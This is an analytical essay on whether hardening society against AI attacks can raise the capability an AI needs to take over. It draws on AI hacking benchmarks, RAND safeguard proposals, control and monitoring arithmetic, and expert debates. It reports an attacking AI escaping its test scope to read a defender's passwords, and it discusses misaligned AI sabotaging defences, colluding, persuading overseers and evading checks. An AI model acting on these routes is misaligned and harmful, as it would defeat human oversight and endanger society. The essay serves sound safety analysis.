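The extra controls probably raised the capability needed. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to complete AISI's hardest range, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But OpenAI's models went from never succeeding with GPT-5.6 Sol to always succeeding with GPT-6 Astra. About eight months separated the first success on the weak network from a perfect record on the hardened one. A jump that sharp suggests that the success rate rises steeply with capability, in which case a measure that halves an AI's odds raises the capability it needs only slightly.

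Attackers can also get past some defences by using more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing used improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

Two other experiments isolate the effect of a defence. In *CyberPersistBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents limited access to an already compromised machine and asked them to keep that access through events such as restarts and cancelled passwords. Five models attempted the same 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls off and then on. Each model had three tries at a task and passed if any succeeded.

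In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker against an AI defender, which was either the same model or a smaller one called alias2-mini. On two of the test networks, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", markers that prove it reached a particular machine.

| Test | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a foothold, GPT-5.6 Sol (the best of five models) | 40.6% of tasks | 13.3% |
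| Keeping a foothold, Kimi K2.6 (the worst of five) | 18.8% of tasks | 5.5% |
| 6-machine network, one machine guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| 6-machine network, all guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| 30-machine network, one machine guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30-machine network, all guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Company network, Opus 4.6 defending | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |
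| Company network, alias2-mini defending | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |

The foothold results come closest to measuring a threshold, because they cover models of different ability. On these tasks, the strongest of the five models did worse with the controls on than the weakest did with them off. This was partly because the agents often treated a security block as an ordinary error and repeated nearly the same command. A better model might not make that mistake, and the controls would then be less effective against it.

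The flag results illustrate the minimum rule. On the 6-machine network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through another, unguarded server with the same flaw. On the 30-machine network, guarding one machine made almost no difference because there were ten equivalent ways in. Guarding every machine stopped the attacker on both networks, but on the larger one the defenders did this by making every server unreachable, which would also have shut out legitimate users.

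On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender almost tripled the time the attacker needed, but the attacker still won because the defender had left default passwords on the monitoring system. In a military scenario, the attacker took 16 machines when there was no defender and none against either defender. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions when there was no defender, while the team ended each defended run within seven hours, once the attacker had stopped making progress. In the first session without a defender, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only three machines.

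Some features of these experiments make the defence look stronger. The defenders had full knowledge of the company and military networks and half an hour's head start. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overstate how easily a defender would detect one. The team ran each test only once or a few times, and most of its members work for a security AI company or for the firm that supplied the company and military networks.

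### Repairing software first

Buterin argues that software security will end up favouring defenders because developers can search for bugs first. If everyone has access to an excellent AI bug-finder, a developer can run it on every change before release, and an attacker who later runs a similar tool will find little. He accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of bugs in the short term. He cites falling bug rates in code written with the best security methods, and better techniques for isolating programs from one another. The bug-rate trend comes from a survey by an AI research tool, so it is not strong evidence.

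Buterin expects bugs to persist for two reasons. Human intentions are complicated, so a program can do exactly what its code specifies and still not do what people wanted. And wherever security isn't critical, companies will keep using better tools to add features rather than improve security. He argues that neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for those systems, superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. This point holds only if some of those copies are helping the defenders.

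The first of his two exceptions may be broader than he suggests. On the company and military networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker got in with passwords that people had left at factory settings, reused or stored where it could read them. It never used a software bug to get in, so bug-free code would not have stopped it.

AI attackers and defenders have been roughly even in direct contests. In the 23 contests reported in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the sides are equal.

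Defenders have begun using frontier AI on real systems. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly hackathons in which teams used it to find and mitigate unknown flaws in the government's public code. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that a model with a high benchmark score may not be able to find and fix real vulnerabilities. In a smaller exercise, AISI used frontier models to find configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, and the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

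Human effort could therefore limit the speed of AI-assisted repair. After an AI finds a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it, while an attacker has to do none of this. Buterin's end state may well favour defenders, but an AI could attempt a takeover before the world reaches it.

### From one network to a society

AISI said in May that its results did not show how AI hacking skill would carry over to defended, real-world systems. Applying the results to a whole society is harder still, partly because an AI's chance of success depends on how many targets its takeover plan needs. For illustration, assume that the 13.3% GPT-5.6 Sol managed with the security controls on is the chance of holding any one of many independent networks. An AI that needed only one network, perhaps to run hidden copies of itself, would be almost certain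 to get it if it tried 100, but its chance of holding ten particular networks at once, such as those of ten national grid operators, would be about two in a billion.

Defences that leave individual networks quite vulnerable could therefore still block a plan that depends on breaching many of them together. But real networks are not independent. If ten grid operators run the same control software, one flaw could open all ten, and the odds of breaching them all would be much closer to 13% than to two in a billion. This makes diversity among systems a form of hardening, even if no single system becomes more secure.

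The experiments also restricted what the AI was allowed to attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, when defenders blocked its intended targets, the attacking AI went after the platform that ran the exercise and the defender's machine. In one run, it read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, from a computer that the two shared. The researchers then separated the attacker's machine from the defender's and declared the other unintended targets out of bounds. A society can also separate its systems, but it can't rely on a misaligned AI to obey rules about what it may attack.

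## Whether defences can hold at any level of capability

GPT-6 Astra took over a test network that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on every attempt. The network's security had raised the capability an attacker needed, but that protected it only for a while. To rule out a takeover, people would need defences that a more capable attacker is no more likely to beat. Suppose every takeover plan had to include a step that no AI, however capable, could complete more than 1% of the time. No plan could then have more than a 1% chance of success, so there would be no takeover threshold for any higher probability. This argument requires that such steps exist and that no plan can avoid them all.

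### Limits that bind a superintelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, hypothesise in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that reliable safeguards are feasible because a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They do not claim perfect defence is possible. They want to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker. Engineers state exactly what the attacker can do, choose building blocks whose strength comes from mathematics or physics, combine them by fixed rules, and add working habits that keep the system usable.

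Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on an earlier RAND working paper by Geist and Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). They draw on three limits: some computations take too long, some information is not there to find, and anyone's ability to change the physical world is limited. Gruetzemacher takes from Geist and Moon's paper the idea that defenders do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on constraints it cannot overcome.

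A few limits are close to certain. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) says that no machine will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. But the true laws of physics may differ from the ones in today's textbooks. Physicists revised Newton's theory after it failed to fit Mercury's orbit. A defence that relies on current physics could fail if a superintelligence found a similar gap.

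Other limits are real but a long way off. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it) by about a trillion, and better chips could multiply it by about a million more. Even that would not be enough to find a 256-bit encryption key by guessing keys one at a time. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work, so even on the generous assumption that the whole gain went into guessing, it would be worth about 60 bits. A 256-bit key would then be as hard to guess as a 196-bit key is today, which is still hopeless. The danger is that a superintelligence would find a method that avoids guessing.

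Most of what an attacker has to work out is easier than finding a cryptographic key. In *From AGI to ASI*, Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) list fundamental limits on superintelligence, but caution that limits on how fast a computer can solve a problem often apply only to the hardest cases. Approximate answers may also be enough. For example, finding the shortest route through thousands of cities can take impractically long, but fast methods can find a route guaranteed to be at most 50% longer than the shortest. Unlike a key, a takeover plan doesn't have to be exactly right, only good enough to work.

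AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until no amount of intelligence can predict what happens next. A plan that depended on exact forecasts of what thousands of people would do over several years would be fragile, but a planner can watch events and adjust. A commenter on the LessWrong copy imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed, which would still not be omniscient.

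Some of these limits also apply to defenders. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that strict containment is impossible in principle because it would require a checker that could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. If an instruction to do harm were added to the end of a harmless program, the new program would be harmful only if the original finished. The checker would therefore also reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

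The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it only rules out a checker that is right about every program. Defenders can still refuse to run any program they cannot verify as safe. They can also use equipment too simple to have hidden behaviour, such as a valve that can only be turned by hand.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a simple problem in which Alice wants to send Bob a message and a hostile AI called AIvan wants to read it. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob respond by adding layers of defence.

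Alice and Bob first move their encryption keys offline, where AIvan cannot find them by breaking into a networked computer. They then shield their equipment with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks the faint radio signals electronics give off, because an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data from those signals. AIvan might then attack the encryption itself. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use, so Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which rely on problems that experts believe even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. This defence could still fail if AIvan finds a method that human mathematicians have missed.

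The last layer, a one-time pad, does not depend on that bet. Alice and Bob share a list of truly random numbers as long as the message, and Alice uses each number once to shift one letter along the alphabet. Suppose her message is STAY and the random shifts are 7, 22, 13 and 4. AIvan intercepts ZPNC. Reversing those shifts turns ZPNC back into STAY, but reversing shifts of 20, 4, 9 and 24 would give FLEE, and some set of shifts would give any other four letters. All 456,976 sets of shifts are equally likely, so however intelligent AIvan is, it can learn nothing from the intercepted letters about which message Alice sent except its length.

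This proof covers every possible method of decryption, including methods nobody has imagined. It assumes that the numbers are random, that nobody else has a copy and that Alice never reuses them. Soviet agencies broke the last rule in the 1940s by using pads with pages the manufacturer had duplicated, and American codebreakers later read at least part of about 3,000 messages.

A one-time pad also does not stop tampering. If AIvan guessed that Alice had written STAY, it could change ZPNC to MHRI without having the pad, and Bob would decrypt the message as FLEE. Alice can guard against this with an authentication code made from further secret random numbers, which AIvan could forge only by a lucky guess.

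AIvan's remaining option is to go through Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning ways round a security system. They argue that persuasion may fail and may expose the attacker. They suggest requiring several people to act together. For example, defenders can split a secret among five people so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing. If AIvan had a 20% chance of persuading each person, independently, its chance of persuading at least three would be about 6%.

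That figure is far less certain than the security of the one-time pad. A more persuasive AI might have an 80% chance with each person, which would raise the overall figure to 94%. A single forged order might also fool all five. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran informal games in which he played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He won some and lost others. A lone gatekeeper is therefore a poor safeguard even against a human persuader, although we can't infer from these games how a group would do against a superhuman one.

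Vermeer and Heitzenrater conclude that each layer of defence makes the attacker spend more time, computing power or energy, and raises the chance of detection, which gives people time to respond. They expect good safeguards to "deny, delay, and expose" malicious actions, but accept that absolute protection may remain impossible. Most of this supports the claim that hardening delays a takeover. Only one-time pad encryption, which protects just the contents of a message, supports the claim that a defence could hold for ever.

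### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 proposal applies the approach to infrastructure. He uses the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers cases where nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and people could get that control back only at extreme cost, or not at all. He wants experts to list every scenario in which regaining control would be impossible, then make changes so that it would be possible in each, even if extremely costly. People might have to shut down a country's power supply, but they would have avoided a takeover.

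In one of his two examples, autonomous robots would need regular cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control. The robots' hardware would enforce this so that no software could override it. If each authorisation lasted a day, an AI that hijacked a million robots would lose them within a day unless it could also obtain new codes. The weak point is that an AI that ran the factories could build robots without the check, so people would have to control the factories too.

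In his other example, all large power stations and grids would keep a physical shutdown that people control and that hacking alone could not bypass. Restarting would take two authorised people with physical credentials. It makes sense to require more people for the restart than for the shutdown. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one official. If all five officials at a plant had to agree to a shutdown, the AI would have a 67% chance of preventing it, because it would need only one refusal. If any of the five could act alone, the AI would have to persuade all of them, and its chance would fall to about 0.03%. However, letting one official act alone would lead to more shutdowns by mistake.

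Both measures are meant to block attacks that would be sure to work, leaving the AI to rely on uncertain ones such as persuasion. Gruetzemacher would add rules on dual-use technology, including monitoring equipment that can engineer organisms or build things atom by atom. He also wants governments to plan for a superhuman attacker, since defences adequate against people may not be enough.

Gruetzemacher's examples depend on the assumption that systems now considered secure would also resist a superintelligence. He cites Vermeer and Heitzenrater for this, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. He acknowledges that both examples need much more technical detail, that it is unclear which organisation could compile and maintain the full list, and that many of the measures may achieve little unless most of the world adopts them.

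### Safeguards that have already failed

Several of these safeguards have failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Someone probably carried it in on a USB drive. A Faraday cage does not stop an employee from walking out with a notebook, and encryption does not protect data once someone tricks the owner into revealing the password. If human spies can do these things, a superintelligence presumably could too.

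Defenders of the RAND approach can reply that Stuxnet exploited a lapse in keeping the machines isolated and did not break any law of mathematics or physics. The attack was also expensive and was eventually discovered, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater would expect of attacks on well-defended systems. I find this reply only half convincing, because such lapses matter more than the limits set by mathematics and physics. Nearly everything that protects a real power station depends on staff following procedures, and a superintelligence would look for times when they failed to.

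Another problem is how much society would have to protect. An AI might not need to defeat most of society's defences if it could kill 1% of the population, about 80 million people, and frighten the rest into submission. To prevent that, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, water supplies, self-driving cars and much else. Putting several trustworthy people in charge of each would be an enormous job, and a fast takeoff might leave no time for it. But a defence at the point of attack works against any AI, including one that a criminal has modified or one whose developer wrongly thought it safe.

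New science could also make old defences irrelevant. A government that had protected itself in 1900 against every known weapon would have been helpless against an atomic bomb in 1945. But the bomb required uranium, huge factories and well over 100,000 workers. An attacker who discovered new physics would still need materials and equipment, and people can watch for unusual purchases and construction without knowing what the attacker has discovered. Such monitoring would not help against a discovery that needed only ordinary laboratory supplies.

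### Plans nobody has thought of

The objections so far concern attacks that people can describe. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Demski argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan we could come up with. Refuting the plans in *AI 2027* one by one would therefore be little evidence about whether the AI could succeed. Under the minimum rule, hardening every route on the defenders' list could leave the threshold where it was, because the easiest route might not be on the list.

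Carlsmith distinguishes between strategies that humans could not have thought of and strategies that humans cannot recognise as dangerous while they are under way. People cannot block the first kind in advance, but might still catch the AI in the act. If a strategy is of both kinds, people on their own can neither block it nor catch it. Even strategies that people could think of may be too numerous to block. Carlsmith's earlier essay *Option control* gives the example of a skilled robber who has to protect a painting from an equally skilled thief, and realises that there are countless ways to steal it, most of which look innocent until it is too late.

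The best reply to Demski is to control something that every plan needs. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity to operate on a global scale. If people can cut off the electricity, they do not have to know what the AI was planning. But an AI could survive as dormant copies on home computers, or persuade people that it was too useful to switch off. Timing also matters. In a separate RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world.

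Another answer is to get help from AI. Carlsmith thinks that blocking a superintelligence's strategies would probably take superhuman ability, both to anticipate attacks and to recognise them. *Option control* considers the possibility that only another superintelligent agent could do this, which would leave people dependent on a group of superintelligences that could take over by cooperating with one another. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible but not certain. Many weaker AIs might be enough, as might systems that do not pursue goals of their own, or tools whose properties people can verify. But Thane Ruthenis, in the same discussion as Demski, warned that tools supplied by a superintelligence could exploit bugs in proof-checking software or in the way people understand the results.

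Carlsmith concludes that robustly restricting a full superintelligence looks extremely challenging without trusted AI that is better than human, and that people should be sceptical of any safety plan that requires doing this without such AI. The RAND work does not overturn this conclusion. Vermeer and Heitzenrater show that certain steps can be impossible for any attacker, but not that a takeover has to include one of them.

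### One message and a whole society

In the AIvan example, AIvan can win only by reading a particular message, and Alice and Bob know who their enemy is. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to the people it wants to control. It doesn't need to break their encryption because they send it their messages. Encryption can protect a secret from outsiders, but it can't show whether an adviser who is given the secret is honest. Because officials trust Agent-5, they would also keep authorising its robots and would see no reason to use the power switch until it was too late.

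Kokotajlo points out that people deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, in which the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, whatever else people do to protect themselves. RAND's page *Planning and Preparedness* still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

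The claim that hardening can rule out a takeover is therefore unproven, and for society as a whole I think it is probably false. The objections are much weaker against the claim that hardening delays a takeover. A plan that nobody has thought of still takes some level of capability to devise and carry out, and an AI just above human level may not have enough.

Defenders can also delay an attack by making it take more steps. In an example from *Option control*, people check one in every thousand of an AI's actions. If the AI needs only five bad actions to escape, there is a 99.5% chance that nobody checks any of them. If better security meant it needed a thousand, that chance would fall to about 37%. A faster AI could still finish before anyone reacted, and a superhuman one might make every action look innocent. But if people can understand the AI's actions, the extra steps would give them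 a real chance of catching it.

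## Whether the threshold rises or falls as AI spreads through society

The takeover threshold can move even if nobody tries to harden society, because companies and governments hand more work to AI every year. Using AI makes these institutions more capable, and so perhaps harder to overpower, but it also puts more of what they own within an AI's reach. If the threshold is already rising, hardening speeds up the rise, but if it is falling, the same hardening might only slow the fall.

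### The case that progress raises the bar

Jacob Cannell (2023), an engineer who writes about AI, made the optimistic case in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He argued against "foom", a scenario in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours, then disempowers humanity. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ calculations. All the high-end AI chips then in the world, fewer than a million, could together do about 10²⁶ a day. If the next step up in ability takes ten times as much computing, an AI that took 10²⁶ calculations to train would need about ten days for that step alone, even if it seized all those chips.

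Cannell accepted that better chips would shorten those ten days. But he added that every year of better hardware without foom also "raises the bar for foom", because people equipped with AI become more capable too. He said much the same about software. The longer progress stays smooth, the stronger the mixed civilisation of humans and AIs that a newcomer would have to outcompete.

The argument that hardening raises the threshold is a good one when a single AI suddenly improves and the rest of society doesn't. An AI with today's hacking skills would have had an easier time in 2015, when hardly any company had used AI to look for flaws in its own software. But the progress that strengthens society also produces stronger AIs. If the threshold rises three points in a year and the best AI gains four, the AI ends the year one point closer to the threshold.

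### A hidden assumption

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* doubted that the threshold has to rise. Let X be the capability of an average person using today's technology, and suppose that taking over the world requires X + C, where C is the lead an attacker needs. Cannell's claim assumes that if technology raises the average person to Y, a takeover will require at least Y + C. The commenter called this "nonsense-math", but it shows where the claim could fail. If X is 10 and C is 5, the threshold is 15. Under Cannell's assumption, raising the average to 13 raises the threshold to at least 18. But if the new technology also cuts the lead an attacker needs from 5 to 1, the threshold falls to 14, even though people have become more capable.

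The commenter gave four reasons for doubt, starting with uneven adoption. Google might improve its security while a small university does not, and someone who follows news about AI impersonation scams may have a grandmother who has never heard of them. Average protection can therefore rise substantially while the least protected remain as vulnerable as before.

That matters because some plans need only part of society. The commenter's example was manipulating a presidential election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, so an AI that could mislead only the most gullible 1% of voters could have decided the result. The threshold therefore depends on the easiest set of targets that would be enough, as well as on the easiest route. But winning an election falls far short of taking over, because the winner still faces courts, opponents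 and another election.

Later stages of a takeover may instead depend on the strongest parts of society, and the average is a poor guide there too. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo imagined a France whose power grid and networks could resist superintelligent hacking. He argued that France would still lose a war against Consensus-1 because it would have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

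The commenter's next reason was that societies mostly fix weaknesses that somebody has exploited or that people expect somebody to exploit. Few people want to destroy civilisation, so weaknesses useful only for that purpose can survive for decades. A ransomware gang wants a water company to pay, and has little reason to work out how to poison a city. An AI seeking control might have one, and the company's long record of surviving ransomware would not help much.

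Yudkowsky made a related complaint in the discussion of Buterin's essay. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. This is slightly unfair, since the United States paused federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, though that was five years after the pandemic began. Defenses built only in response to a disaster will come too late if the first disaster is a takeover.

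The last reason is that some tools make people both more capable and more vulnerable. The commenter imagined everyone having a personal AI agent that knows all their passwords and automatically switches to the latest model. An attacker who once had to break into thirty accounts would then have to break into only one. A misaligned new model would receive millions of people's passwords without breaking into anything, and it would receive them on the day of its release, when its developers knew least about how it behaves in the world.

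Personal agents of this kind could lower the threshold. Uneven adoption and unfixed weaknesses are less serious, because on their own they only stop it from rising. The commenter would still have bet that technology makes takeover harder overall, though with very high uncertainty. Another commenter doubted that relying on machines makes the world safer, since a dangerous AI could reach so many other systems through the internet. Cannell replied to several other comments on his essay but not to these two.

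### Years of human-level AI

How far the threshold moves before superintelligence arrives also depends on how long society has AI of roughly human ability. *The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, suggests that this period will be short. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. If AI passes human level that quickly at everything, superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

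Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the comments. He argued that if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and all remote jobs exist for several years before superintelligence, it will arrive in a crucially different world. The importance of AI would be far more obvious to everyone. Researchers could study human-level AIs to find out when misalignment occurs, and use them for alignment research and for guarding against superintelligence. These AIs might themselves be misaligned, but he thought people could probably control them.

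A defender of the essay asked whether even three such years would change its conclusion. Shlegeris replied that they would make the question much harder to analyse, and that after analysing it he thought takeover was about a third as likely. His own estimate for takeover was about 35%. Another defender thought that people who plan to use this period are too confident about what it will look like. Their hopes, from better research tools to partly friendly AIs, might all fail for the same reasons.

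Yudkowsky objected that slow progress does not remove the need to get things right the first time. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However much its keepers learn from the baby, those lessons have to work on the adult the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. He argued that this is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred.

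Shlegeris agreed that some risk is unavoidable but disagreed that the lessons would probably fail. An AI might start plotting long before it could win, as individual humans sometimes do, and people could then study the plotting and test remedies. Or it might become far more capable than people before it started plotting, and people would then have a very capable assistant that was not yet working against them. The danger is greatest if AIs become willing and able to take over at about the same time, and he saw no strong reason to expect that.

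Most of this dispute is about alignment, which bears more on whether an AI would try to take over than on whether it could. But hardening faces a similar problem, because people can test a defence only against AIs too weak to take over, then have to rely on it against one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which a third of people's solutions fail at that point, and concluded that everyone dies. A commenter replied that good safeguards back each other up, so two-thirds of them working could be plenty.

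Both could be right about different parts of a defence. Suppose, for illustration, that each safeguard has a two-thirds chance of holding and that they fail independently. If six safeguards protect a single route, the chance that at least one holds is 99.9%. If six routes have one safeguard each, all six must hold, and the chance of that is only about 9%. With three safeguards on each route, the chance that every route stays blocked rises to about 80%. A few years of human-level AI could provide many extra safeguards, though those with a shared flaw would add less protection.

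Those same years would also give people time to become dependent on AI. MIRI expects AI to become more entangled with the world economy, which would make the most advanced systems harder and more expensive to switch off. Governments could still keep critical infrastructure from depending on AI, but MIRI thinks they may be running out of time.

### A state of vulnerability

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how dependence on AI could become dangerous. Because an AI's capabilities and inclinations are hard to assess, the playbook focuses on people's decisions about where to deploy it, what means of acting on the world to give it (its affordances) and what to authorise it to do with them (its permissions). For example, a company might give an AI the means to make payments by connecting it to the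 company's bank account, but require a manager to approve each payment.

They advise people to give an AI only the permissions its task requires, a long-standing rule in computer security called least privilege, but they do not expect people to follow it. Even if companies start out careful, they will be able to make money by letting more capable systems do more, and a company that holds back may lose out to a rival that does not. An AI could also expand its own access by exploiting a flaw or by manipulating users who don't understand what they are granting.

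The result is what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI has, or could obtain for itself, enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. For instance, when users asked some early GPT models about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute", because the string had hardly ever appeared in their training.

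An AI can cross the takeover threshold without becoming more intelligent. Suppose an AI would have to be far better at hacking than any human to seize control of a country's electricity grid from outside. If the grid operator puts the AI in charge of running the grid, probably to save money, the AI no longer needs to hack in. The operator has lowered the threshold for that AI, perhaps without anyone noticing.

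Stix and colleagues argue that a society in this state will almost certainly suffer a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. That follows only if the danger persists. A 1% chance every year adds up to about 63% over a century, but if better safeguards halved the chance each year, starting from 1%, the total would never reach 2%. Their "loss of control" also includes disasters that people could contain at great cost, so proving that a loss of control is coming would not prove that a takeover is coming. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any of this is.

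The claim about the direction of economic pressure is more convincing than the claim of near-certainty. It also conflicts less with Cannell's argument than it first appears to, because Cannell was describing an AI that has to overpower society from outside, while the state of vulnerability mostly concerns AIs that people have let in. The same decision can protect against the first kind of AI and increase the danger from the second. For example, if a hospital uses an AI to repair flaws in its software and gives it an administrator's password so that it can work quickly, the hospital becomes harder for every other AI to attack but much easier for that one.

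The developers of the most capable models also sell them to many customers, so an AI capable of attempting a takeover would probably start with a lot of inside access. The threshold for such a model may well be falling, so the commenter's bet that it is rising looks optimistic. The hospital could get much of the benefit at less risk by letting the AI propose repairs and having its own staff install them. That would be slower and cost more, and Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to save time and money to prevail.

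### Defences built by a misaligned AI

People may also ask a misaligned AI to do the hardening, and Demski worried that it would quietly do the work badly. Davidson replied that this would be risky for the AI, because if people noticed that it had missed an insight it should have had, they could train it not to hold back. That training might also remove the misalignment. He compared this to sabotaging alignment research, where an AI also risks exposure.

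Kokotajlo thought an AI like Consensus-1 could easily get away with funding plenty of impressive defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it. He compared this to OpenAI. If the company's leaders cared a lot about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would be designing better ways to govern their own company and lobbying to make them compulsory for everyone. They aren't, yet few people take this as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus that they obviously should be doing these things.

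His analogy exposes a weakness in Davidson's proposal to compare a model's fifty best ideas with fifty from human experts. Suppose an honest model would typically agree with the experts on thirty. A dishonest model could then leave out the important idea without arousing suspicion, because twenty omissions would be normal. The test would work much better if honest models hardly ever missed anything on the experts' list.

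Lukas Finnveden, another participant, questioned the analogy. He said a few non-profits could not make OpenAI change its governance, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society probably could have a substantial effect. If all of OpenBrain's staff wanted strong defences, their position relative to their AIs would be more like the government's than the non-profits'. Kokotajlo agreed that a company united in distrust would be "a different situation", and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted Agent-5 and a few junior employees who did not. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the people in charge would look for hidden behaviour than about what an AI could hide.

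Some kinds of sabotage would be hard to find even for people looking for it. A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI could invent an unusual virus, then design air filters that stop every virus except that one. The filters would pass any test that used known viruses. Simple equipment gives an AI less room to do this. A filter that traps particles above a certain size should also trap a new virus above that size. Engineers can check such a filter without knowing anything about the virus, but they can't inspect ten million lines of security software in the same way.

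Another safeguard would be to have one company's AI check another's work, but this works only if the AIs do not conspire. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, since a single defector could expose the rest. People can also make promises through legal institutions they have reasons to uphold, while an AI that is lying and breaking the law to seize power is an unreliable partner. Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs, but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that an AI with modest wants might settle for much less, and that a few people could make such an offer without everyone's agreement.

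If Davidson is right, the threshold is higher with several leading AI developers than with one. He thought Buterin's argument was a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into a single project, because one developer that solved alignment could help defend everyone against the others. On Finnveden's view, though, extra developers add little protection unless at least one has an aligned AI.

### Measuring and paying for resilience

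Nobody tracks the takeover threshold, so there is no record of whether it has been rising or falling. There is also little evidence on deliberate efforts to raise it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) describes work on societal resilience as uneven and largely untested.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Milan Gandhi, Peter Cihon, Owen Larter and Rebecca Anselmetti, adapts existing methods for studying resilience to other dangers. It proposes sets of indicators for a country's vulnerability to AI-related risks, its capacity to cope with them, and its capacity to adapt. In a cyberattack on hospitals, for example, dependence on a single software supplier would be a vulnerability. Staff who could work from paper records for a week would add to coping capacity, and a health ministry that could change its purchasing rules afterwards would add to adaptive capacity.

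The framework is based on the view that a risk assessment has to cover both a model and the society that uses it, which is also the first premise of the argument for hardening. But to help estimate the takeover threshold, indicators would have to measure the weakest important points and not just national averages, because a country could score well overall while one neglected supplier has access to every hospital. The indicators would also have to cover many countries, since an AI can choose where to begin.

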